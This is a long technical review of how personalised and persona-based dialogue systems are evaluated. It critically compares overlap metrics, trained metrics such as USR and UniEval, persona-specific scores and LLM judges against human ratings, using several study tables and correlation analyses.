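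Zhang and Traum found that LAPDOG's code damaged the conversations used for both training and testing. In one seven-line example, it kept only lines 2, 4, 6 and 7 and gave line 4 to the wrong speaker. Line 6, "A little bit. I can get into Taylor Swift", answered a question about country music that had been removed. After such a history, even the crowdworker's real reply may make no sense. The overlap metrics did not reveal the problem because they compare the reply only with the reference answer, not with the conversation before it.

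Some of the stories also contradicted the persona. For a third grader who loved Disney World, the retriever found a story about an adult working there in customer service. LAPDOG sometimes brought up the persona abruptly. After a conversation about being an electrician in Texas, it generated a reply about being a recluse who built robots.

Zhang and Traum ran the original code, confirmed that LAPDOG still scored higher on the damaged conversations, and then retrained both systems on the full ConvAI2 dialogues. The table shows their results beside the original ones for the small version of T5. The two studies may not have scored the same replies, so only the gaps between the two systems within each study are comparable.

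| Conversations | System | F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Mean rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged (Huang and colleagues) | Without stories | 13.90 | 3.03 | 14.15 | – |
| Damaged (Huang and colleagues) | LAPDOG | 14.62 | 3.23 | 14.44 | – |
| Full (Zhang and Traum) | Without stories | 17.23 | 8.03 | 19.75 | 2.71 |
| Full (Zhang and Traum) | LAPDOG | 18.06 | 6.56 | 19.27 | 2.43 |

On full conversations, LAPDOG kept its lead in F1 but lost it in BLEU and ROUGE-L.

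The ratings come from 20 randomly chosen test conversations. Four raters saw three anonymous replies to each, in shuffled order: LAPDOG's, the one from the model without stories, and the crowdworker's. Two raters were people (Traum and a master's student in computer science) and two were LLM judges (OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1). Each rater gave every reply a single score from 1 to 5 for coherence, engagement, relevance and consistency with the persona, and also ranked the three replies. Both people were outside annotators, which suits a system that keeps to an assigned persona.

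| Rater | Without stories | LAPDOG | Crowdworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2.60 | 2.45 | 3.60 |
| Second person | 3.05 | 2.45 | 4.10 |
| o1 | 2.55 | 2.25 | 3.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.65 | 2.55 | 4.20 |

All four raters scored LAPDOG lower on average than the model without stories, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first rater's gap of 0.15 amounts to three points in total over 20 conversations, and that rater's rankings put LAPDOG slightly ahead. The second rater accounts for more than half of the overall gap. The study therefore removes the evidence that stories improved the replies, but it does not establish that they made them worse. The raters clearly preferred only the crowdworkers' replies.

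Zhang and Traum also conclude that overlap metrics differ sharply from human judgment. Their correlations support this for single replies, although 20 conversations give only rough estimates. The metrics' average correlations with two people's ratings ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. The two people agreed only moderately with each other, with average correlations of 0.44 for ratings and 0.52 for rankings. But if 0.44 is the reliability of one person's ratings, a metric without random error could reach a correlation of about 0.66 (√0.44), so disagreement between the raters does not explain correlations close to zero.

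The metrics seem to do better at ordering the two systems. BLEU and ROUGE-L ranked the model without stories above LAPDOG, as the raters did, and only F1 reversed the order. This is weak support for the metrics, since chance alone would put two systems in the raters' order half the time, and the raters' own preference was uncertain. But the agreement means that the LAPDOG study cannot show that overlap metrics rank systems wrongly.

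The paper's most optimistic conclusion, that LLM judges "closely replicate" human judgments, is stronger than its data support. The correlations between a person's ratings and an LLM judge's averaged 0.43, almost the same as the 0.44 between the two people. The LLM judges therefore matched a person about as well as another person did, but neither match was very close in this study. The second person agreed with DeepSeek-R1 significantly less than with the first person, although Zhang and Traum say they found no significant differences of this kind. The second person's agreement with DeepSeek-R1 was also not significantly higher than with any of the three overlap metrics. The sample is too small for the lack of a significant difference to show that LLM judges are interchangeable with people.

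### Where overlap metrics are still useful

Overlap metrics are easy to compute and repeatable, which was useful even to their critics. Zhang and Traum could use the published scores to check that their copy of LAPDOG behaved like the original before they changed anything. A developer can treat a sudden drop in BLEU as a sign that something in the software has broken, then read the replies to find out what.

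The metrics work best when only a few answers are acceptable. In *SQuAD*, where the answer to each question is a short passage from a text, one person's answers scored an F1 of 86.8 against other people's, and most mismatches involved inessential words. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better when a dialogue system only has to put fixed content into words, such as a restaurant's name and address, but they did not test this. More reference answers per conversation would also help, although Liu and colleagues thought open conversation would need too many. Earlier work on Twitter conversations found that BLEU did not correlate strongly with human ratings even with several reference answers.

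Using an LLM judge instead of BLEU as the training signal can also improve systems that adapt to their users. In *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025), an assistant trained with an LLM judge scored 31.9% higher on one benchmark than a version trained with BLEU. If a similar judge also produced the benchmark scores, however, the comparison was biased towards the judge-trained version.

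For personalised systems, this leaves these metrics useful only for testing whether the system can recall a fact with one correct answer, such as the date of the user's next appointment. F1 is a reasonable first check for such questions, but it doesn't measure whether the reply has the right tone or whether the system should have mentioned the fact at all. Recall also needs a second check, because a wrong reply can score highly. If the stored fact is "Your sister is allergic to nuts", the reply "Your sister is not allergic to nuts" has an F1 of 0.92.

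## Trained metrics that need no reference answer

Reference-free metrics score a reply using the conversation before it and any persona the system had to follow. Human ratings are too expensive to collect in the quantities that training requires, so designers train most of these metrics on ordinary conversations between people. They assume that the reply a person wrote at a given point fits better there than a reply taken from elsewhere.

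### How USR scores a reply

In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi built a metric of the same name from RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a very large amount of English text. They trained the model further on conversations from the dataset they wanted to evaluate, and built two kinds of sub-score from it.

One part of USR measures the likelihood of the reply. It hides one word of the reply at a time, and a language model estimates how probable that word is, given the conversation and the rest of the reply. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. In "I have two dog", "dog" gets a low probability because "dogs" fits much better, so the score penalises awkward or garbled replies. The score also depends on length, since every extra word adds another term to the sum.

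The other measures how well the reply fits. The researchers gave RoBERTa a context x and a reply r, and trained it to tell whether r was the real next line or a random line from elsewhere. The score is the probability that the model assigns:

fit score = P(r is the real next line | x, r)

In one version x contains the conversation and the persona, and in another only the persona. Mehri and Eskenazi expected this score to reflect both how interesting and how relevant a reply is. A reply such as "I agree" is common among both the real and the random lines, so the model learns to give it about 0.5. A reply that suits only this conversation can score higher.

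The last step combines the sub-scores into one number. Dialogue researchers had rated every reply for overall quality and for five specific qualities: whether it was understandable, whether it was natural, whether it was interesting, whether it fitted the conversation, and whether it used the persona. A regression found the weights that best predicted the overall rating from the other five, and its predictions correlated with the real overall ratings at 0.97. USR applies the same weights to its automatic sub-scores. Mehri and Eskenazi call the metric unsupervised, which is true of the sub-scores, but the weights come from human ratings.

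Those weights differed between annotators. One cared most about naturalness, while another paid more attention to whether a reply used the facts provided. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that adjusting the weights could tailor USR to an individual. For an assistant that adapts to its user, the metric could then reflect how much each user values each quality. It would still not measure whether a travel plan suits the person who asked for it, because none of the sub-scores does.

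### What USR achieved on PersonaChat

Mehri and Eskenazi tested the metric on 240 replies to PersonaChat conversations, three quarters from chatbots and the rest newly written by a person. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. The last row shows how closely pairs of annotators agreed.

| Score | Overall quality | Fits the conversation | Uses the persona | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
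| Likelihood of the reply | 0.08 | 0.21 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Fit with the persona only | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Fit with conversation and persona | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| USR, combined | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| METEOR, an overlap metric that accepts synonyms | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Two annotators | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Nearly all of USR's correlation with human ratings comes from one sub-score, which does better alone than the combined metric. The Pearson correlation of 0.48 that the paper's abstract reports for USR is this sub-score's, while the combined metric's is 0.47. The sub-score that compares the reply only with the persona is useless, possibly because many real PersonaChat replies ignore the persona, which leaves the model little to learn from.

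Even the best figure is well below the noise ceiling. If two annotators agree at 0.66, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.85, so a perfect metric could reach a correlation of about 0.92. The combined metric does worse still on interest, with no relation to how interesting people found a reply.

The paper also reports that USR ranked whole systems perfectly. But there were only four systems, counting the human writer, so a random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of being right, and word F1 also ranked them correctly. Mehri and Eskenazi recommend USR for choosing between settings during development, alongside human evaluation, and say that nobody should use it to claim that one system beats another.

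### Follow-up remarks and yes/no questions

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) introduced FED, a metric that needs no training beyond an existing chatbot model. FED uses DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit discussions, to play the user, and calculates how likely the user would be to make certain remarks next. For each quality, the researchers wrote positive and negative remarks in advance:

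FED score = likelihood of a positive remark − likelihood of a negative remark

The score goes up if "Tell me more!" is a more likely response to the chatbot than "You already said that". The paper covers eighteen qualities of replies and whole conversations, and reports moderate to strong correlations with human judgments.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, took a different route with UniEval, which turns each quality into a question such as "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?" T5 assigns probabilities to the answers "Yes" and "No", and the score is

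P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the reply scores 0.75. To teach the model when to answer "No", the researchers spoiled good texts. For summaries, they swapped in a sentence from another summary to break the coherence, or repeated, deleted and shuffled words to damage the fluency. They used 30,000 examples for each quality, half of them good. They acknowledge that some examples labelled bad are fine, because deleting an unimportant phrase may leave a sentence fluent.

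On Topical-Chat, UniEval's average Spearman correlation with human ratings of four qualities was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for USR. UniEval also did better on understandability (0.47 against 0.33), which it had not been trained on. However, Zhong and colleagues did not test UniEval on conversations with personas.

### How results change with the dataset

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* tested 23 metrics on ten datasets. The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings of single replies. ConvAI2 is an extended version of PersonaChat. DailyDialog contains conversations about everyday life, and two research groups separately collected ratings for it. The last column covers conversations with the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku.

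| Metric | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog, first set | DailyDialog, second set | Meena and Mitsuku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| USL-H | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| GRADE | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| MAUDE | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| FED | −0.03 | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | – | – |

USL-H works much like USR but also checks that the reply is grammatical. MAUDE was trained on PersonaChat to distinguish real replies from random ones, and it is of little use on the other datasets in the table. USR depends less on its training data, since the version tested here was trained on Topical-Chat and still did well on both persona datasets.

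The two DailyDialog columns differ mainly because of the replies, not the conversations. The second set mixes replies from a weak model with replies written by people, which are easy to tell apart. All the replies in the first set come from two stronger models. A high correlation may therefore show only that the test contained some very bad replies.

FED's figures are low partly because the study averaged the metric's many scores into one. FED did better on whole conversations with Meena and Mitsuku, where its correlation was 0.22 and most other metrics were close to zero.

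All these results come from chatbots built in 2021 or earlier, some of them small models that produced obvious nonsense. The correlations were already low for the strongest chatbots in the study, so there is little reason to expect higher ones for current assistants. USR's correlation with human ratings was 0.40 for systems that pick a reply from existing text but only 0.13 for systems that write their own, as current assistants do. USR, GRADE and several others also did worse as conversations grew longer, which is a serious weakness if an assistant has to draw on months of past chats.

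### Metrics aimed at the persona

General metrics treat the persona as one more piece of context, whereas some specialised ones measure only whether a reply matches it. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), a survey of evaluation methods, lists a score called C, which adds up how strongly the reply agrees with each sentence of the persona description. An entailment model measures this agreement by estimating whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

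Suppose a metric compares a reply with each sentence of the persona. It adds 1 if the sentence follows from the reply, subtracts 1 if the reply contradicts it, and adds 0 otherwise. If the persona includes "I have a dog", the reply "I have no pets" gets −1, which usefully flags the contradiction. But if the partner has just said that their mother is in hospital, "I'm sorry, how is she doing?" gets 0, while "I have a dog and I love the beach" gets 2 if the persona mentions both. Almost anyone would prefer the first reply, although the second expresses the persona better.

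A character's manner of speaking matters as well as the facts. Miyazaki, Kanno and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Exploration of Evaluation Metrics for Persona Characteristics of Text Utterances*, wanted to filter lines for a chatbot that plays a fictional character. They chose ten characters from two Japanese anime series, *Sword Art Online* and *Case Closed*, and proposed two metrics.

Persona speaker probability comes from a classifier that learned from the characters' lines in the shows to guess who is speaking. The score of a new line is the probability that the classifier gives to the intended character. Persona term salience needs no trained model. It scores each term, in this case a pair of neighbouring words, and averages over the line:

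salience = share of the character's lines with the term × log(number of characters / number who use the term)

If one of five characters uses a term in 20% of their lines and the others never do, its salience for that character is 0.2 × log 5, or about 0.32 with natural logarithms. If all five use it, its salience is 0, however often they use it. A line that mentions an "older brother" therefore scores high for Leafa, a character who often talks about hers.

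To check the metrics, the researchers had people write 2,070 lines in character for each series and picked about 500 of them at random. Five crowdworkers who knew the series judged whether a given character was likely to say each line, and the number of "likely" answers was the human score. Correlations with this score ranged from 0.20 to 0.67 across characters for speaker probability, and from 0.11 to 0.48 for term salience. Counting the words a line shared with a description of the character was almost useless, with correlations from −0.10 to 0.13. Speaker probability did well for Heiji (0.52), who speaks a strong regional dialect, so the metrics seem to work best for characters with a distinctive way of talking.

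One reason the correlations are not higher is that the speaker probabilities for the five characters must add up to 1. A plain line such as "Thanks" therefore tends to get a low probability for every character, even though people can think all five would say it.

More importantly, the crowdworkers judged only whether a character would say the line, not whether they liked it or whether it answered what the other person had said. A high correlation would show that the metric measures how well a line fits the character. That would be useful for keeping unsuitable lines out of a role-playing system, which is what Miyazaki and colleagues built the metric for, but it would not predict which chatbot people enjoy talking to.

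### When people chat with the system themselves

In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) used ratings from people who had just talked to the chatbots to test both general metrics and the value of a persona. They ran five models with and without a persona of about five sentences, which made ten systems. Crowdworkers chose a topic, chatted for at least ten turns, and then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with seven statements, for example that the conversation was fun or that the chatbot stayed on topic.

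Each worker talked to five of the systems and, unknowingly, to a deliberately bad chatbot that replied with random lines in which some words had been replaced. Ji and colleagues dropped every worker who did not rate the bad chatbot significantly lower than the rest. This removed 76 of 249 workers in the first round and 109 of 248 in the second. To correct for strict and generous workers, they then converted each worker's ratings to standard scores, which show how many standard deviations a rating lies above or below that worker's average.

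In a repeat of the whole experiment, the ten systems' overall scores correlated at 0.969 with those from the first round. That is very stable, but each score is an average over roughly 100 conversations. Individual workers agreed much less, with correlations most often between 0.6 and 0.7. The ten systems also differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

Against these scores, the automatic metrics did badly:

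| Metric | Correlation with the overall human score |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | −0.88 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.80 |
| METEOR | −0.32 |
| USR | −0.23 |
| USR, fit with the persona only | 0.21 |
| FED, with the larger DialoGPT | 0.53 |
| FED, with the medium DialoGPT | 0.59 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L ranked the systems in nearly the reverse order of the human ratings. A likely reason is that the best-rated models pick lines that people wrote, while the worst-rated ones generate bland, common phrases that share more words with the reference answers. The researchers also computed the overlap scores on a standard test set, not on the conversations that workers had rated. With ten systems, a correlation must be above about 0.63 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so neither FED's positive result nor USR's negative one is firm. FED was much better at identifying repetitive chatbots (a correlation of 0.84 with the medium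 model). USR's persona check tracked whether the chatbot stayed on topic (0.75) and was consistent (0.65), but the study reports 48 such correlations, and a few would look strong by chance.

The personas did not help. The table shows the overall standard scores when workers chose the topic and, in a third round, when they received a sentence from the chatbot's persona as the topic.

| Model | Free topic, no persona | Free topic, persona | Persona topic, no persona | Persona topic, persona |
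|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-Encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Poly-Encoder | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory network | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | −0.09 | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| LSTM | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.24 | −0.20 |

Four of the five models scored lower with a persona in both settings, and the worst model scored about the same. Some of the differences are small, and Ji and colleagues conclude that personas either lowered the ratings or left them unchanged. The biggest drop was in staying on topic, where the Bi-Encoder fell from 0.96 to 0.40. Even when the topic came from the persona, the Bi-Encoder stayed on topic better without the persona (1.01 against 0.53). These models seem to have brought up their persona at the expense of what the other person was saying, which would raise a score such as C. Newer models may use a persona more skilfully, but the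 study of ChatGPT users' memories found that pushing the model to use personal context also made its answers less popular.

### UniEval in a 2026 study

Researchers still use trained metrics, partly because they cost little to run. Joko compared four reference-free metrics on availability, cost and performance, and chose UniEval to check the quality of LAPS, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers expressed their real tastes in recipes and films and, guided by a language model, also wrote the assistant's replies. Joko did not rely on human ratings because crowdworkers' ratings vary a lot with the wording of the task and from person to person, and because the aim was only to confirm that LAPS was about as good as existing datasets. Joko also argued that any bias in the metrics towards machine-written text was unlikely to inflate LAPS's scores, because people wrote the replies.

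LAPS scored 0.87 for recipes and 0.88 for films, slightly above the best of the comparable datasets (0.86). PersonaChatGen, a dataset written entirely by a language model, got the highest scores for naturalness and understandability, which fits the bias Joko describes. That bias could also have helped LAPS a little, since a language model guided its writers. Joko left out the aspect of UniEval that checks replies against given facts, so the scores don't measure whether the assistant's suggestions matched the user's tastes.

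A later chapter of the same thesis compares UniEval with human ratings of conversations between people and recommendation chatbots. At least three outside annotators made each judgment. For the film recommendation conversations, UniEval's Pearson correlation with their ratings was 0.31 for the relevance of a reply, 0.18 for how interesting it was, and 0.40 for the overall impression of the conversation. Agreement between pairs of annotators on the same three measures was 0.61, 0.39 and 0.57 across the full dataset. An LLM judge given the same instructions as the annotators reached 0.56 for overall impression on the film conversations.

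## Language models as judges, compared with outside annotators

An LLM judge takes less work to set up than USR or UniEval, because a developer only has to write instructions for an existing model such as GPT-4.1. In studies of personalised replies, agreement between LLM judges and outside annotators has ranged from almost complete to almost none. Much of this variation seems to depend on whether the annotators applied a written criterion or said which reply they preferred.

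### How an LLM judge works

A judge's prompt usually describes the quality to assess and the scale, then gives the conversation, the reply and some information about the user, such as a persona or past chats. Some judges of personalisation get no such information. In *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025), the judge is given only the user's instruction, a reference answer and the reply, and it scores the reply from 0 to 4 for similarity to the reference in content and writing style. This judge can recognise a paraphrase that BLEU would miss, but it still measures closeness to one reference answer.

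The simplest judge answers with a whole number, so many replies get the same score. A method called G-Eval gets finer scores from the same model. The model first writes out the steps it would follow to assess a quality such as coherence, and those steps go into the prompt. The score is then an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability P that the model gives to each one, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out:

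score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

Suppose the model gives one reply a 3 with probability 0.3, a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.1. The reply's score is the weighted average, 3.8. Another reply, which gets a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, scores 4.4. A judge that reported only the most likely rating would have given both replies a 4.

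When developers cannot see the probabilities, they run the same prompt many times and average the answers. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) averaged about 100 answers for each score it gave to summaries of opinions, while the critique-and-refine study averaged 20. For the first reply above, an average of 20 answers would typically miss the true score by about 0.13, and an average of 100 by about 0.06.

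A judge can also compare two replies and pick one. Models sometimes favour a reply because of its position, such as when it comes first, so many studies shuffle the order at random. Shuffling stops this bias from helping one system over many comparisons, but individual choices can still be wrong. Showing every pair in both orders reveals how many choices depend on position. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) did this in *PersEvalBench* with 403 pairs, each with a good reply and a faulty one. On average, five LLM judges picked the same reply in both orders in 90.5% of pairs, and their accuracy over the two orders was 89.0%. In the other 9.5% of pairs, the judges were right in exactly one of the two orders, which contributes 4.75 points to the accuracy. They therefore picked the good reply in both orders in about 84% of pairs, and the faulty one in both orders in about 6%.

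### Agreement when the criterion is written down

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. Its test for reward models uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a question-answering dataset that links each question to earlier ones by the same person. Each question comes with a list of about five points that person wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote two answers to each question, one prompted to cover those points and the other to avoid them.

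Five annotators then divided the pairs among themselves and scored every answer from 1 to 5. When an annotator criticised an answer, the model used the criticism to rewrite it. It rewrote answers in 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second, and a final human checker then approved everything. The table gives the range of average scores across three subject areas.

| Answers | Factual accuracy | Relevance | Helpfulness | Covers the user's list |
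|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written to cover the list | 4.94–4.99 | 4.97–4.99 | 4.89–4.97 | 4.84–4.93 |
| Written to avoid the list | 4.55–4.72 | 4.50–4.63 | 4.30–4.55 | 1.44–1.49 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of answer differ only in how well they suit the user. However, the second kind was also slightly worse in general, by up to 0.67 points for helpfulness, though the gap on the user's list is about five times as large.

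The LLM judge was Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, which scored each answer against the list. It favoured the same answer as the annotators in 2,758 of the 2,830 pairs (97.5%). In most of the others it gave a tie where the annotators had a preference, and it contradicted them in only nine. However, the annotators favoured the intended answer in all but three pairs, so almost none of the pairs were hard to judge. The result shows that a language model can check an answer against a list as people do. The study used single questions and answers, so it doesn't show whether the same holds over a long conversation.

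Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, trained models with user profiles drawn from posts on the social network Bluesky. To check their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, they asked nine graduate students in computer science to read a user's profile and choose the more personalised and useful of two answers to the same question. The students made 419 choices, and the judge agreed with the majority in 90.1% of cases, with a κ of 0.80. Many of the choices were probably easy, because the answers came from models before and after training, and the judge's scores for those two stages differed by 0.8 and 1.7 points out of 10 on average. Taking the majority also removed some of the individual students' errors.

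*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) examines assistants that misuse stored preferences. In its example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep, and the assistant suggests fast tracks. GPT-4.1 and two annotators used the same guidelines to rate the severity of five kinds of error from 0 to 5. Agreement was 0.87 on a weighted κ, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 4 against a 5 counts one twenty-fifth as much as a 0 against a 5.

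The researchers did the hardest part of the judging in advance by telling GPT-4.1 in its instructions whether to ignore the preference, take it into account or let it decide the answer. When GPT-4.1 had to work this out alone, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 95% for people. For preferences that it should have ignored, the figures were 28% and 86%.

Even with a written criterion, a language model's ratings may agree only modestly with people's. *Puda* (2026), a study of how much personal data an assistant needs, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings with those of eight people on three criteria. The correlations were 0.53 for matching the user's preferences, 0.45 for pleasant surprise and 0.49 for being grounded in the data. *Puda* suggests that the model stuck to the criteria while people also relied on unstated context. It still calls the model a robust judge because the model reproduced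 the trends across conditions, but that claim applies to averages, not to individual replies.

### Reward models that know nothing about the user

Ma and colleagues designed their 2,830 pairs mainly to test reward models, including general language models that choose between two answers. Gemini 3 Flash did best, picking the intended answer 72.36% to 75.94% of the time, depending on the subject area. The paper presents this as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation. But the researchers gave none of these models the user's list or earlier questions, because most reward models are trained to score only a question and an answer. Without information about the user, a model can only guess what that person wants.

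Ma and colleagues attribute the accuracy above 50%, the rate expected from random guessing, to an overlap between personal wishes and generally good advice. For a question about a problem at work, one point on the user's list was communication with their supervisor, which many people would recommend anyway. Style may also have helped a little. A simple program given only how often each answer used common words such as "the" and "of" identified the intended answer 61% to 65% of the time. But when another model reworded every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most about two percentage points, so style is probably not the main reason.

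When Gemini 3 Flash received both the user's list and the user's earlier questions, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. It had an advantage because it had written the answers from the same lists, but the result shows that the pairs are not ambiguous. The reward models lacked knowledge of the user. Adding the user's earlier questions to the prompt lowered their accuracy, but using a second model to turn those questions into a predicted list brought accuracy back to its original level and often above it.

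The researchers also tested whether reward models that do well on the pairs are more useful in practice. A small assistant model wrote 16 answers to each question, the reward model picked one, and the LLM judge scored it against the user's list. In another test, the reward model provided the training signal for the assistant. Only six reward models were included.

| Reward model | Average accuracy on the pairs | Rank on the pairs | Rank when picking from 16 answers | Rank as a training signal |
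|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork, 1 billion | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The ranking on the pairs has Spearman correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 with the two practical rankings. Two earlier benchmarks did worse, at 0.03 to 0.14, and Ma and colleagues call theirs a faithful predictor. But with only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. They argue that their rankings are robust because each accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs. That makes each accuracy precise, but it doesn't make up for the small number of models. The model that came last on the pairs, with accuracy barely above chance, came second in both practical tests.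 An LLM judge scored those tests, so they don't show which assistant people would have preferred.

### Agreement when people say what they prefer

People can agree about what a reply is like and still disagree about whether they want it. In one comparison from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human judges called one reply more heavily qualified and the other more direct. Two of them preferred the qualified reply and five the direct one. Of 21 language models, 8 preferred the qualified reply and 13 the direct one. A judge could identify both qualities correctly and still disagree with two of the seven people about which reply is better.

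*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) collected preferences of this kind. A language model extracted facts about users, such as being a Java developer, from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Three crowdworkers, serving as outside annotators, decided which facts were relevant to a new question. Five models then wrote one reply that used the relevant facts and one generic reply. The same three people compared the replies in 80 cases, once for each relevant fact, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the generic reply) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one). This produced 1,101 ratings.

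The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised replies to be no better than the generic ones. That figure includes ties, so the share judged worse may be less than half. The average rating was 3.18, just above the neutral 3. The five models also acted as judges, and the table compares their judgements with the annotators'.

| Judge | Average rating | Spearman correlation with the annotators' average |
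|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 3.41 | 0.111 |

Every LLM judge gave higher ratings than people did. According to the paper's text, commercial judges followed people's preferences better than open-weight models, but its table shows Llama, an open-weight model, slightly ahead of the commercial judges. Llama also overrated personalisation the most. A judge can correlate well with people's preferences and still overrate personalisation, because correlation ignores a constant shift in the scores. A team that used Llama to decide whether to personalise at all would greatly overestimate the benefit, although Llama was no worse than the other judges at finding the replies where personalisation helped most.

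Zhang, Liu and August conclude that LLM judges are unreliable substitutes for human evaluation. Testing that conclusion requires accounting for disagreement among the annotators, whose ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such annotators' ratings has a reliability of 0.59. The highest correlation a judge could be expected to reach with that average, the noise ceiling, is therefore 0.77 (√0.59). The best judge reached about half of that.

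The best judges are a poor guide to the annotators' shared opinion, but one extra outside annotator would not be much better. A fourth annotator who was as noisy as the first three and shared their opinions would have an expected correlation of √(0.325 × 0.59), or 0.44, with the first three's average. Llama and Claude came fairly close to that, GPT-5.4 was somewhat further away, and Qwen and Gemma fell well short. The calculation treats all disagreement as noise, although some of it may reflect lasting differences in taste.

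In a study of booking conversations, LLM judges compared even better with an extra annotator. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, had one language model play a customer with a personality such as extravert or disagreeable, while another model helped the customer book a hotel or restaurant. The assistant either knew nothing about the personality, was told to adapt to whatever it noticed, or received the name and description of the trait. Two LLM judges read pairs of conversations and picked the one the customer would find more satisfying. Two crowdworkers also judged each of 175 of these pairs. The table shows how often the LLM judges and crowdworkers agreed, with κ in brackets.

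| Choices compared | Judge and annotator | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59.0% (0.34) | 47.4% (0.19) |
| Only those where both picked a winner | 76.3% (0.53) | 65.1% (0.30) |

Ties explain part of the disagreement between judges and people. The annotators rated the two conversations about the same in 22% of comparisons, while the two judges did so in 0.6% and 7.4%. When both judges picked the same conversation and the annotators did not call a tie, the judges' pick matched the annotators' 83.2% of the time.

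People can agree with a machine more often than with each other if its choices are less noisy than theirs. The calculation used earlier for repeated votes assumes that all disagreement is random. Under that assumption, 65.1% agreement between annotators implies that a perfect judge would match about 77% of their choices, and the LLM judges matched 76.3%. This fits the LAPDOG study, where LLM judges matched a person about as well as another person did.

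The annotators and the LLM judges were both guessing what an invented character would like, using the same list of criteria. The study supports using LLM judges in place of outside annotators for that purpose. It did not measure any real customer's satisfaction, so it gives no evidence about whether either group could predict it.

### Judges that reward visible personalisation

The ratings are inflated partly because some LLM judges rate replies higher for showing knowledge of the user. Zhang, Liu and August found a related bias in an earlier step of their study. When asked which facts about a user should influence a reply, each annotator chose about 20% of the facts, while the LLM judges chose 40% to 60%. In one example, a small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

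Noise cannot explain this gap, because the average κ was 0.43 between two annotators and 0.60 between two models, but only 0.30 between a model and an annotator. The models shared a standard that the annotators did not, so agreement among several LLM judges is weak evidence that they are right. Training the small model on the annotators' decisions raised the share of its "relevant" labels that were correct from 27% to 61%.

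The researchers then compared replies that mention a fact about the user outright, such as by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning", with replies that don't. Several judges with downloadable weights rated the replies with a mention higher. The annotators rated the two kinds almost equally, with a difference of 0.03 points. GPT-5.4 was close to the annotators, at −0.07, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated replies with a mention 0.39 points lower. A judge can therefore be biased in either direction. The paper describes such mentions as robotic or intrusive, but its annotators didn't penalise them, possibly because the facts were about somebody else.

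Models that mentioned facts more often in their own replies also tended to reward such mentions more when judging. The correlation was 0.90, but it was based on only five models. If the pattern holds, a team that uses the same model to write and judge replies will overrate them.

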